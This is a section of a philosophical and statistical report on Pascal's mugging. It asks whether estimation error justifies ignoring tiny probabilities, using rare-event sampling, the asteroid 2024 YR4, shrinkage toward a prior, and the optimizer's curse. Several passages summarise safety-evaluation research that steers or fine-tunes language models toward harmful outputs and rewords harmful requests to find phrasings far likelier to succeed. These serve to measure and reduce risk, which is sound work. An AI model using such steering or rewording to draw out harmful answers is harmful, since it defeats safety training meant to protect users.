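According to premise 2 of the error-based ground, more computation does not remove the error in a very small credence. This is true of some sources of error and false of others. Computational error is the gap between the credence an agent reaches and the one its evidence and prior support, and more thinking can narrow it. Evidential uncertainty is what remains after the agent has fully worked through the available evidence. Most real estimates contain both, and the table separates them by source.

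| Source of error | Example | What reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few samples from a fixed model | A thousand runs of a simulation that fails once in a million | Computation |
| Slips in calculation | A lost minus sign | Computation |
| Unworked consequences of known facts | A detective who has every clue but no suspect | Computation |
| Unknown parameters | An asteroid's exact position | New data |
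| An inadequate model | Kelvin's Earth without radioactive heat | New data, or a wider search for models that old data can test |
| Unknown unknowns | A danger nobody has thought of | The same, but less reliably |

### Sampling from a fixed model

In a simulated dice game, the program specifies every rule and number, so each probability has an exact value. Someone who doesn't know that value needs only computation to find it.

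A language model is a much larger program of the same kind. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random using probabilities it calculates from the text so far. Once training has ended, a given prompt has an exact probability of producing, say, an insult, but there are far too many possible responses to add up the probabilities of all the insulting ones. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2 Small, which has 50,257 possible tokens and so about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of just ten tokens.

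The obvious alternative is to draw many responses and count the insults. By the 1/√(np) rule, reducing the typical error to 10 percent takes 100/p draws, or 100 billion if p is one in a billion. Two older techniques, importance sampling and splitting, can need far fewer.

Suppose a program tosses 30 fair coins and we want the probability that they all land heads. The answer is 2⁻³⁰, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so we can check each method against it. Plain sampling would take about 107 billion runs to get within 10 percent of that value.

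Importance sampling makes the event more common and then corrects for having done so:

1. Replace the fair coins with coins that land heads 90 percent of the time. All 30 now land heads in 0.9³⁰ of the runs, or about 4.2 percent.
2. Give each success a weight, which is its probability with the fair coins divided by its probability with the biased ones. Here the weight is 0.5³⁰/0.9³⁰, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸.
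3. Add up the weights of all the successes and divide by the number of runs. On average this gives 0.042 × 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ again.

About 2,260 runs are enough for a typical error of 10 percent, which is some 48 million times fewer than plain sampling needs.

Splitting keeps the coins fair and breaks the event into stages that are each more likely. The probability of 30 heads is the probability that the first ten coins land heads, times the probability that the next ten do if the first ten did, times the probability that the last ten do if the first twenty did. Each of these is 1 in 1,024.

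1. Toss the first ten coins about 307,000 times. Around 300 of these attempts will come up all heads.
2. Discard the failures, copy the successes until there are 307,000 attempts again, and toss the next ten coins in each.
3. Do the same for the last ten coins, then multiply the three success rates.

With 300 successes at a stage, the estimated success rate is typically within about 6 percent of the true rate, and the product of the three estimates is within 10 percent of its true value. The procedure takes about 920,000 short runs, and plain sampling would take over 100,000 times as many.

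Splitting resembles the engineer's method of multiplying the failure rates of three safety devices, but it does not assume that the failures are independent. Each stage starts from runs that got through the previous one. If a flood disables the first device, the second stage starts with the flood already in progress, provided the simulation includes floods.

### Rare outputs of language models

With coins, we know exactly how to bias the tosses and where to put the stages. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried importance sampling where nobody knew this in advance. They estimated how often a random input of a specified kind would make a particular token the top choice for the next token in three small language models. They measured the true probabilities with 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and picked tokens with probabilities between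 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then had only 2¹⁶ runs of the model, or 65,536, which is too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once. Importance sampling did best. Methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated into its tail did worse, though still better than plain sampling.

Researchers have since moved from single tokens to whole responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered the internal activity of safety-trained models to make them more willing to give harmful answers, then weighted those answers as in the coin example. Their method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang and colleagues instead changed the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, until the rare event became common. They tested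 this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. In their most easily checked setting, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation needed to change the weights.

The gain can also be small or negative. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, used a form of splitting to estimate how often a small story-writing model would turn a harmless opening into a toxic story, which happens about once in 80,000 attempts. Their method sorts half-written stories into groups and gives promising groups more continuations. Compared with plain sampling, it was about twice as efficient with the best grouping, less than half as efficient when stories were grouped only by how toxic they already were, and less than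 a fifth as efficient with random groups. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average whatever the grouping, but with random groups about 91 percent of the estimates were exactly zero. An agent who got one of these zeros and took it at face value would treat a real possibility as impossible, only because the groups were poorly chosen.

Sampling may not always be necessary. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) approximated the distribution of values in a neural network layer by layer, without running any inputs through it. In some cases this was over 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. So far the method works on networks with random weights and simple, mathematically defined inputs, which are much easier to analyse than a trained language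 model.

Checking any of these methods on very rare events takes a lot of computation. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused Wu and Hilton's measurements and pointed out that for a token with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four cases. The "true" probability therefore has a standard error of about 48 percent. Parulekar and Liu also developed a splitting method, which sometimes gave estimates that were far too low. They traced these to the distribution they had fitted to the model's internal values, not to a shortage of samples, so more samples from that distribution would have made the estimates more precise but still too low.

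Even that mistake is computational, because the language model was available all along, and enough plain sampling from it would have exposed the problem without any new facts about the world. These methods let an agent get the answer sooner, with less computation, and premise 2 is false for this kind of error.

### Slips and unworked consequences

Mistakes in calculation can survive for years in careful work. Ord and colleagues mention a bug in a search routine in Java's standard library, which appeared only with very long lists and went unnoticed for nine years. They also mention a Mars probe that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used Imperial units and another expected metric ones. They regard independent replication as the most effective remedy. Two independent calculations, like two independent safety arguments, will rarely both be flawed, and even then they will rarely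 give the same wrong answer. Cheap computation makes it affordable to do every calculation twice.

Proof checkers are stricter, because these programs accept a derivation only if every step follows from stated rules. Writing a derivation in enough detail for a checker used to be very slow. For example, the proof for one operating system kernel took 20 person-years. By 2026 language models could write many such derivations, so cheaper computation makes this remedy cheaper too.

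A proof checker can confirm that a derivation is valid, but not that the model fits the world. A program proved never to crash from a memory error could still crash because of a faulty chip. For the Mars probe, a checker could have confirmed all the arithmetic in both programs and still missed the mismatch in units, unless someone had included the units in the statement to be proved.

An agent can also calculate correctly without drawing all the conclusions its knowledge supports. Pascal treats 10¹⁸ happy days as just a large number, but it is about 2.7 quadrillion years, or 200,000 times the age of the universe. For the mugger to keep his word, Pascal would have to stay alive and happy long after the last stars had burned out. *Pascal's Muggle* makes a similar point about a mugger who claims to run our world as a computer simulation. The claim is short in English, but a full account of it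 would have to include the physical laws of the mugger's own universe and the state of mind that led him to make the offer. A week's thought about such details could move Pascal's credence a long way from 10⁻¹⁶ without any new evidence.

Experts also miss consequences of what they already know. Anyone could have noticed the gap in the Brookhaven safety argument by reasoning alone, though Tegmark and Bostrom needed an estimate of how fast planets form to correct the argument.

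The agent can sometimes arrive at a good credence without finishing the reasoning. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. No computer can find an input that produces one particular string, but the strings are as good as random, so the probability that a random input produces that string is very close to 2⁻²⁵⁶. Someone who knows this can estimate an extremely small probability accurately without finding such an input.

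### Unknown parameters

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers soon realised might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. On 18 February 2025 NASA put the probability at 3.1 percent, the highest it had recorded for an asteroid of that size or larger. By 24 February, after several more nights of observation, NASA had lowered it to 0.004 percent. The log odds fell by almost three units in six days, about as much as would be needed to reverse Pascal's decision in Arnauld's example.

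Faster computers would not have helped, because the theory of gravity was adequate and the orbit was easy to calculate. The uncertainty came from the calculation's inputs, the asteroid's position and speed, which astronomers knew only approximately. The orbits that fitted their measurements reached the Earth's neighbourhood at points scattered along a narrow strip. If the strip is 100 Earth diameters long, the Earth lies somewhere on it, and every point is equally likely, the probability of an impact is 1 percent. If better measurements shorten the strip to 33 Earth diameters and the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3 percent. If the next measurements shorten it to ten Earth diameters and the Earth is no longer on it, the probability drops to almost zero.

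The example also explains why the figure rose before it fell. The 3.1 percent estimate was about right for the measurements available on 18 February, though the rise and fall made some people suspect that the astronomers didn't know what they were doing. A computer a million times as fast would have produced the same number that day, and only another observation of the asteroid could change it.

Computation can still help an agent get more out of data, for example by finding a faint asteroid in old photographs. But it cannot recover information that the photographs do not contain. So premise 2 is true for unknown parameters.

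### Inadequate models and unknown unknowns

Model uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the theory or model behind an estimate is adequate. Running an inadequate model for longer makes its output more precise but doesn't correct the errors in the model itself.

Forecasts of how language models will behave in public use have this problem. The model is fixed, but the forecaster has to make assumptions about what people will type. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of a few hundred test prompts was to produce a harmful output. They plotted the ten highest probabilities on a scale where such extremes tend to form a straight line, then extended the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a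 factor of ten of the correct value. The method assumes that the later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied this method to real prompts flagged as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. They also describe how a forecast can fail even when both sets of prompts come from the same distribution. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in public use will contain about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on the rare ones, no amount of analysing common prompts will make the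 forecast accurate.

A wider search can sometimes find what is missing. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, keeping roughly the same meaning. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² of giving a harmful answer to a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. For one of the rewordings, the probability was 1.5 × 10⁻³, some 300 million times higher. Further sampling with the original wording would never have revealed this, but finding it took only computation and no new data about users. The search cannot show how often people use the riskier wording. That frequency is again an unknown parameter, and estimating it requires records of real use.

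Science has examples of the same thing. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. In 1915 Albert Einstein found that general relativity, which he had developed for other reasons, accounted for the difference. Astronomers had had the observations for decades but lacked the hypothesis to test against them. In principle an agent with enormous computing power could have come up with the theory and checked it against Le Verrier's figures much earlier.

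Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is a less hopeful case. An agent searching through possible flaws in his argument might well have listed an undiscovered source of heat inside the planet. But measurements of the Earth's temperature could not reveal whether such a source existed or how strong it was. The search would have shown the agent that Kelvin's range was too narrow, but the agent could not have found the right one until someone discovered radioactivity.

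Unknown unknowns are possibilities that no hypothesis under consideration describes. An agent can reserve some probability for "something else", but this catch-all makes no predictions, so it is unclear how evidence should change its probability. If every hypothesis the agent is considering fits the data badly, it has reason to think that something is missing, but it doesn't know what. Computation helps by adding hypotheses, which old data may then support or rule out. But the agent cannot tell how many possibilities are still missing, or whether any data it already has would bear on them.

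Premise 2 is therefore partly true for inadequate models and unknown unknowns. Computation removes the error when a search finds the right hypothesis and existing data can test it. Otherwise the error stays until someone makes a new observation.

### How low the error can go

Suppose an estimate contains two independent errors, each typically two orders of magnitude. One comes from limited computation and shrinks in proportion to 1/√(computation), and the other comes from missing data. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total on the log-odds scale is

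√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8.

With 10,000 times more computation, the first error shrinks to 2/100, or 0.02, and the total becomes

√(0.02² + 2²) ≈ 2.0.

The estimate was typically off by a factor of nearly 700 and is now off by a factor of 100. Using 16 times more computation would have brought the total error down to 2.06 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 115. Computation beyond that helps very little, so an agent who wants a better estimate should spend its money on data.

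In the example, computation has become 10,000 times cheaper and the estimate is still off by a factor of 100, far more than premise 1 requires. This seems to confirm premise 2, but the 2.0 that remains is a different kind of quantity from the error that disappeared.

### Two meanings of "error"

The following argument is original to this report. Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶ contains an error only if it differs from some correct value. There are two candidates for that value, and neither supports the claim that estimation error justifies ignoring very small probabilities.

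Error could mean the gap between Pascal's credence and the credence that his evidence and prior support. Such error is computational by definition, because someone who has worked through all the evidence perfectly has none, however little evidence there was. If this is what "error" means, unlimited computation removes it and premise 2 is false.

The other candidate is the true chance. Pascal may think that the chance could be any of several values, and if his evidence does not settle which, no amount of thought will. Premise 2 is then true. But expected value already averages over the possible chances. Suppose Pascal has worked through everything he knows and concludes that there is a 10 percent probability that the chance is 10⁻¹⁵ and a 90 percent probability that it is 10⁻¹⁹. His credence that he will get the prize is

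0.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ + 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ ≈ 10⁻¹⁶,

and with a prize of 10¹⁸ days the offer is worth about 100 days. That is what it would be worth if he were certain that the chance was exactly 10⁻¹⁶. The possible chances differ by a factor of 10,000, and at the more probable one he should keep his wallet. His doubt about the chance is nevertheless already in the calculation, and counting it again as a separate reason to reject the offer would be counting it twice.

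In the mugger's case, the possible "true chances" are the credences Pascal might have after learning more, since strictly speaking no physical process gives the mugger a chance of being honest. If Pascal follows the rules of probability, those credences must average out to his current one. With the asteroid, for example, astronomers knew on 18 February that further observations would eventually move the probability close to 0 or 100 percent. They did not know which, and 3.1 percent was the right figure to use until they found out. The later fall to 0.004 percent does not show that anyone should have ignored the risk on 18 February.

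Doubt about the chance matters if the agent can learn more before deciding. In the example, finding out that the chance is 10⁻¹⁹ would stop Pascal from giving up a wallet worth one day for an offer worth a tenth of a day. He has a 90 percent probability of finding this out, so the information is worth about 0.8 days to him. That may justify some investigation, but it doesn't justify dismissing the offer without investigating.

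No real agent has unlimited computation, and Pascal, who had only a few seconds in an alley, surely had a large computational error. A defender of the error-based ground could appeal to this, but the argument would then weaken as thinking takes less effort, just like the effort-based ground it was supposed to replace. Even now, computational error is a reason to correct an estimate, for instance when an option looks attractive only because its estimate is the highest of many noisy ones, and the corrected figure need not be zero.

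The defender could also object that Pascal made up the 10 percent and 90 percent weights, which may be as unreliable as the original 10⁻¹⁶. But if they differ from the weights his evidence supports, computation can correct them, and if his evidence leaves several sets of weights open, he can average over those too. A third reply is that evidence this poor does not support any single number, so there is nothing definite to average. Philosophers who defend imprecise credences hold this view, which belongs with premise 3 because it concerns what an agent may do about uncertainty that remains.

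### Disagreement over priors

The argument so far assumes Pascal's prior. Two people with the same evidence and unlimited computation can disagree if they start from different priors. This disagreement may be an error that is neither computational nor already included in the average.

Evidence often reduces such disagreements, but it does little to reduce them when the probabilities are very small. Suppose that Pascal's prior for the mugger's powers is 10⁻¹⁶ and a friend's is 10⁻²², a difference of six units of base-10 log odds. If they agree on how strong a piece of evidence is, it adds the same amount to both their log odds. A small trick that is 1,000 times as likely if the mugger is genuine moves them to 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁹, still six units apart. The gap stops mattering only when the evidence is strong enough to convince both of them.

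*Pascal's Muggle* measures the strength of evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. A hypothesis with a prior of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, needs 20 bits to reach even odds. Pascal would need about 53 bits and his friend about 73. With 80 bits, both would be more than 99 percent sure that the mugger was genuine. That much evidence can be easy to obtain, since a record of 80 coin tosses provides 80 bits about the exact sequence in which they fell. A tiny prior therefore doesn't stop people from changing their minds when they get good evidence. But a stranger's word alone provides nowhere near 80 bits, so Pascal's and his friend's estimates still differ by a factor of about a million.

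A prior can be in error only if there is a correct prior. Suppose there is one, and any agent could in principle work it out by reasoning alone. Then anyone with a different prior has reasoned badly or not far enough, and unlimited computation would correct this as it would any other failure to work out a consequence.

Suppose that several priors are equally reasonable. Pascal and his friend then disagree, but neither has made a mistake. Each has a definite credence to act on, and neither credence becomes zero just because someone else could reasonably have used a different prior.

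Pascal might also be unsure which prior is right. He can then average over the candidates, as he did with the possible chances. Equal weights on 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻²² give about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, half his original figure. Adding the much lower prior barely changes the decision, because an average of very unequal numbers depends mostly on the largest. He would have to give the lower prior more than 99 percent of the weight to bring the value of the offer below that of his wallet.

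Disagreement over priors is a serious practical problem. It may partly explain why specialists and superforecasters were still far apart on human extinction after four months of argument, and more computation might not have brought them together. But it does not make premise 2 true in the sense that the error-based ground requires. The premise is false if "error" means a mistake about what the evidence and prior support. If "error" means uncertainty that remains after perfect reasoning, the premise is true, but the expected value already includes that uncertainty. An agent who wants to ignore the possibility because of that uncertainty has to show that premise 3 is true.

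## Shrinking a noisy estimate towards a prior

One argument for premise 3, the claim that a large error permits an agent to ignore a possibility, is mathematical. Restaurant reviews illustrate it. If one restaurant has three reviews that average 5 stars and another has 200 that average 4.75, most people would choose the second, because three reviews are too few to trust. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this example in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) to argue against ranking options by their estimated value alone.

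Karnofsky also described how BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, dealt with the problem. The site added ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at its overall average of 3.66 stars. The same rule would give the first restaurant (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13, or about 3.97 stars, and the second about 4.70. Moving a noisy estimate towards a prior in this way is called shrinkage, and the noisier the estimate, the further it moves. The prior here is what a diner would expect of a restaurant before reading its reviews.

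### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky treats the value of an action in the same way. Suppose Pascal knows from experience how much his actions usually achieve, and his prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of his actions have values between −1 and 1, and fewer than 1 in 30,000 have values above 4. Someone then gives him an estimate, X, of the value of one action. The error in the estimate is also normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s.

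To combine the two, Pascal takes each possible true value v and multiplies its prior density by the likelihood of getting the estimate X if v were correct. The product is proportional to

exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(X − v)²/2s²),

which is another bell curve. Its peak, which is also its mean, is where v² + (X − v)²/s² is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = (X − v)/s², and therefore

v = X/(1 + s²).

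Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the adjusted value is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance:

(0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X/(1 + s²).

Karnofsky then considers an estimate so rough that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X, and sets s equal to X. The adjusted value becomes

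X/(X² + 1),

which is just under 1/X when X is large. A larger claim is therefore worth less than a smaller one.

In Pascal's case, the unit is one happy day. He estimated the mugger's offer at 100 days. If the error is also 100 days, the adjusted value is 100/10,001 of a day, or about a quarter of an hour. If the mugger multiplies his promise by 100, the estimate and its error both rise to 10,000 days, and the adjusted value drops to about nine seconds. The mugger does best with an estimate of one day, which is worth half a day after the adjustment. Pascal's wallet is worth a whole day, so he should refuse every offer whose error is as large as its estimate.

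Shrinkage differs from discounting to zero because the offer keeps a small positive value, which better evidence can raise. If Pascal had k independent estimates of X, each with a standard error of X, the variance of their average would be X²/k and the adjusted value would be kX/(k + X²). When X is 10, one estimate gives an adjusted value of about 0.1, and a hundred estimates give 5.

### What makes larger claims count for less

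The adjusted value falls as the claim grows only because Karnofsky lets the error grow too. If the error is fixed, the adjusted value is X/(1 + s²), which is a constant fraction of X.

| Estimate X | Adjusted value if the error equals X | Adjusted value if the error is always 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 99 |

In the last column, the mugger can get the wallet by promising enough to push the estimate above 101 days. Large claims lose value as they grow only if the error grows faster than the square root of the claim.

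Pascal's error plausibly does grow that fast. His estimate is a probability multiplied by a prize, so a larger prize magnifies any mistake about the probability. But such mistakes are multiplicative, making the probability, say, ten or a thousand times too high or too low. Errors like that are symmetric in log odds and do not follow Karnofsky's bell curve.

The bell curve also allows every value between 0 and X, whereas the mugger will either keep his promise or not. Steven Kaas uses a simpler model for cases like this in a reply to Karnofsky on the forum LessWrong, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). The true value is either 0 or the estimated value E, and p is the probability that it is E. The adjusted value is then

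p × E,

which falls as E grows only if p falls faster than 1/E. A claim ten times as large has to be more than ten times less credible.

Kaas illustrates Karnofsky's point with an imaginary charity that wants to invent "metawidgets". The value of a donation is 0 with a probability of 0.4999, 1 with a probability of 0.5, and 100 with a probability of 0.0001, so the expected value is 0.51. An analyst, who finds the correct value half the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random, reports a value of 100. A report of 100 is therefore four times as likely if the true value is 100 as it is otherwise. The report raises the expected value only to 0.54, because a value of 100 was so improbable to begin with.

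Now suppose the highest value is 10,000 instead of 100, with the same prior probability and an equally unreliable analyst. The expected value is 1.5 before the report and 4.5 after it, and the larger claim now dominates the decision. Noise alone therefore doesn't justify ignoring a large claim, and most of the discount has to come from a prior that gives larger values lower probabilities.

Karnofsky accepts that the crucial question is whether the prior probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He expects any reasonable prior to fall that fast, because the alternatives have strange implications, such as that we should pay Pascal's mugger. Kaas replies that a probability should come from a model of the world, not from a wish to avoid certain decisions. One proposal for a steeply falling prior, in which the probability that a claim to affect N people is true falls in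 proportion to 1/N, needs separate treatment.

### The LessWrong reply

Kaas's main objection is that Karnofsky's prior is far too confident. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity concerned with risks from artificial intelligence, funded Kaas's reply and had an interest in its conclusion, but anyone can check the arithmetic. If the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its density at 10 is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻²², times its density at 0. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 favours a true value of 10 over a true value of 0 by a factor of only 1.65, so it makes almost no difference to a claim that the prior has practically ruled out.

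Kaas suggests testing such priors with an imaginary coin that always lands heads if an extraordinary claim is true, and is fair otherwise. Most people would start to change their minds after a few dozen heads in a row. Someone with Karnofsky's prior would need about 72 heads to consider a value of 10 as likely as a value of 0, and over 7,200 heads for a value of 100.

A prior like this would also have led to bad predictions in the past. Kaas quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who notes that vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity spending in rich ones. Under a bell curve, a charity has less than one chance in hundreds of billions of being more than seven standard deviations above the median.

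Karnofsky said the argument also works with a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of an action's value follows a bell curve. Kaas agrees only in part, because high values contribute much more to the mean of such a distribution. Suppose the prior is centred on a value of 1, and both the prior and the error have a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms. An estimate of 100 then shrinks to about 13, and one of 10,000 to about 128. The shrinkage is severe, but the larger estimate is still ten times the smaller one.

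Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related problem in a comment on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post. One of Karnofsky's graphs combines the standard prior with an estimate of 10 whose error is only 1, which gives an adjusted value of 5. But the prior and the estimate both make a value of 5 very unlikely. If both were right, an estimate that high would occur less than once in a trillion times, so Pascal should suspect that one of them is wrong instead of averaging them. Statisticians often handle such conflicts with a heavier-tailed prior, and *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) explains that such a prior penalises extreme observations less. Yudkowsky's objection does not apply to the mugging formula, where an estimate of 10 is unsurprising because its error is also 10.

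Kaas also warns that an estimate may already include a prior. Pascal arrived at 10⁻¹⁶ partly because he knows strangers hardly ever have magical powers. If that figure is what he believes after taking everything into account, 100 days is already the adjusted value, and shrinking it again counts the same scepticism twice. GiveWell later applied this argument to its own work in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, where it considers a proposal to rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of their estimated cost-effectiveness. GiveWell expects this would over-correct, because in most cases the numbers it puts into its models already reflect its posterior beliefs.

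Shrinkage gives only limited support to the argument that estimation error justifies ignoring very small probabilities. It corrects one computational error, the failure to consider the prior properly. A credence that already reflects the prior and all the evidence therefore needs no adjustment, and shrinking it further would count the prior twice.

### Karnofsky's answer

In the comments under Kaas's post, Karnofsky agreed that the adjustment does not rule out charities that work on human extinction. He had meant to rule out only those that rely on the size of the stakes and offer no strong argument for their impact. He also said that his prior describes how good an action is compared with the alternatives, so it does not give an extremely low probability to any particular event. Suppose one action has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and another has a 50 percent chance of saving one.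 The first looks vastly better, but the second may also have a tiny chance of enormous indirect benefits. If so, the real difference between them could be modest.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead used this reading to answer the vaccine objection in a comment on the same post. A few shares have risen enormously, but that does not show investors could have known in advance which to buy. Similarly, some charities have achieved extraordinary results, but a narrow prior over expected value is wrong only if people could have predicted those results at the time.

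This is a better defence of the prior, but it changes the argument. Pascal could now refuse because keeping his wallet might also have a tiny chance of doing enormous good. He would need a reason to think the two chances are comparable, and the unreliability of his estimate is not one.

In a later essay, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) rejected the idea that people should lower a probability because they are uncertain about it. He called this "highly flawed", and said the same of raising small probabilities to avoid overconfidence. However large N is, he would happily pay a dollar for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, which is worth ten lives on average, but not for a stranger's promise to save them. He is therefore not defending a general rule of ignoring small probabilities.

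The essay also states that the argument does not need a normal prior. If an estimate is so vague that it makes no value more likely than any other, combining it with almost any informative prior gives roughly that prior. However, Karnofsky added a note that the model uses medians rather than means, because extremely heavy-tailed distributions have unrealistically high means. This is a serious limitation here, since an expected value is a mean. Take a prior in which an action's value is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/√x. Its median is 4, but its mean is infinite, so an agent who ignores the mugger's estimate and returns to this prior still has no finite expected value for the action.

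### The best of many noisy estimates

Shrinkage is also useful for claims that are not extreme. An agent who compares several options and picks the one with the highest estimate will probably have overestimated its value. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their main examples in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as the expected value that an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. The gap between an estimate and that value is close to what this report calls computational error.

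The proof compares W, the option with the highest estimate, with B, the option that is truly best. An estimate's error is the estimate minus the true value. W's error is at least W's estimate minus B's true value, because B is truly best. That difference is at least B's error, because W has the highest estimate. If each estimate is correct on average, B's error averages zero, so W's error averages zero or more.

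The error grows with the number of options. Suppose all the options have the same true value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.24 for 1,000 options and 4.87 for a million. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an upper bound of √(2 ln n) on the average for n options, so the growth is slow. But if the errors are in orders of magnitude, with each estimate typically off by a factor of ten, the highest of a million estimates is typically too high by a factor of more than 70,000.

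The error is smaller when the true values differ. With three options whose true values are −1, 0 and 1, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler first reported 0.22, but revised it in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. Errors that all the options share also matter less. If every plan for an oil field relies on the same guess about how much oil there is, a wrong guess tends to raise or lower all the estimates together rather than favour one plan.

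Cheaper computation can therefore make the curse better or worse. Suppose an agent estimates the value of ten equally good options, with an error of 1 on each, and then gets 100 times more computation. If the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(computation), using it all on the same ten options reduces the average overestimate for the top-ranked option from 1.54 to 0.15. Using it to add 990 options, with the same error of 1 on each, increases the overestimate to 3.24. An agent who picks the remote possibility with the highest estimated expected value out of a million should expect that estimate to be much too high.

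The choice may still be a good one. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the same point about experiments that compare treatments. If every option has the same prior and the same error, shrinkage lowers all the estimates by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged.

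Shrinkage can change the ranking of options when some estimates are noisier than others. With a prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 shrinks to 1.6. An estimate of 5 with a standard error of 3 shrinks to 0.5, so the option with the lower estimate has the higher expected value. Shrinkage also matters when the option with the highest estimate is compared with something of known value, such as Pascal's wallet.

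An agent who shrinks estimates correctly benefits from looking at more options. Suppose that true values and errors each have a standard deviation of 1, so the right adjustment is to halve every estimate. The best of ten estimates is 2.18 on average, and that option's true value averages 1.09. The best of a million estimates is 6.88 on average, with a true value of 3.44. Searching a million options rather than ten roughly triples both the overestimate and the value of the option chosen. Without the adjustment, the agent would give up as much as 6.88 in value for an option worth half that.

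Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round a model writes four new versions, tests them on a small set of questions, and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current version. With 16 questions, the winners' average advantage over the other versions in their round differed by 5.0 percentage points from their advantage on separate questions. Shrinkage reduced the gap to 0.6 points. But over whole runs, a shrinkage-based rule for accepting changes led to no better final results than keeping whichever version scored highest.

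### Finding the right prior

The right amount of shrinkage in these calculations follows from the prior, which real agents rarely know. Ben-Haim describes the Bayesian solution in his lecture notes and then asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, gives a more detailed version of this objection. An organisation with long records of its estimates and the measured results could work out a prior from them. But nobody has rigorously measured the results of most charitable programmes, and many causes are too new to have results.

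Karnofsky concedes much of this. A charity that treats parasitic worms could be grouped with other deworming charities, with health charities, or with charities in general, and each grouping would give a different prior. When BeerAdvocate reduced the weight of its prior, lesser-known beers overtook the ones that had dominated its list. Karnofsky prefers to rely on intuition, which he thinks draws on more information than he could write into a formula. The Coverage Critic essay replies that anyone who really has a prior can draw it and do the calculation. It argues that people who can't are using ordinary good judgement, and that calling this a Bayesian adjustment makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

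Even a prior based on data can fail in individual cases. Hu and Tang took their prior from a separate pilot study and used it to predict how much the first accepted change in a run would be overrated. With 16 test questions, the average prediction was 9.0 points and the average result was 9.1. But in one setting they predicted 5.9 points and observed 1.9, and in another they predicted 7.0 and observed 12.9. Each of these figures comes from only four to six changes, however.

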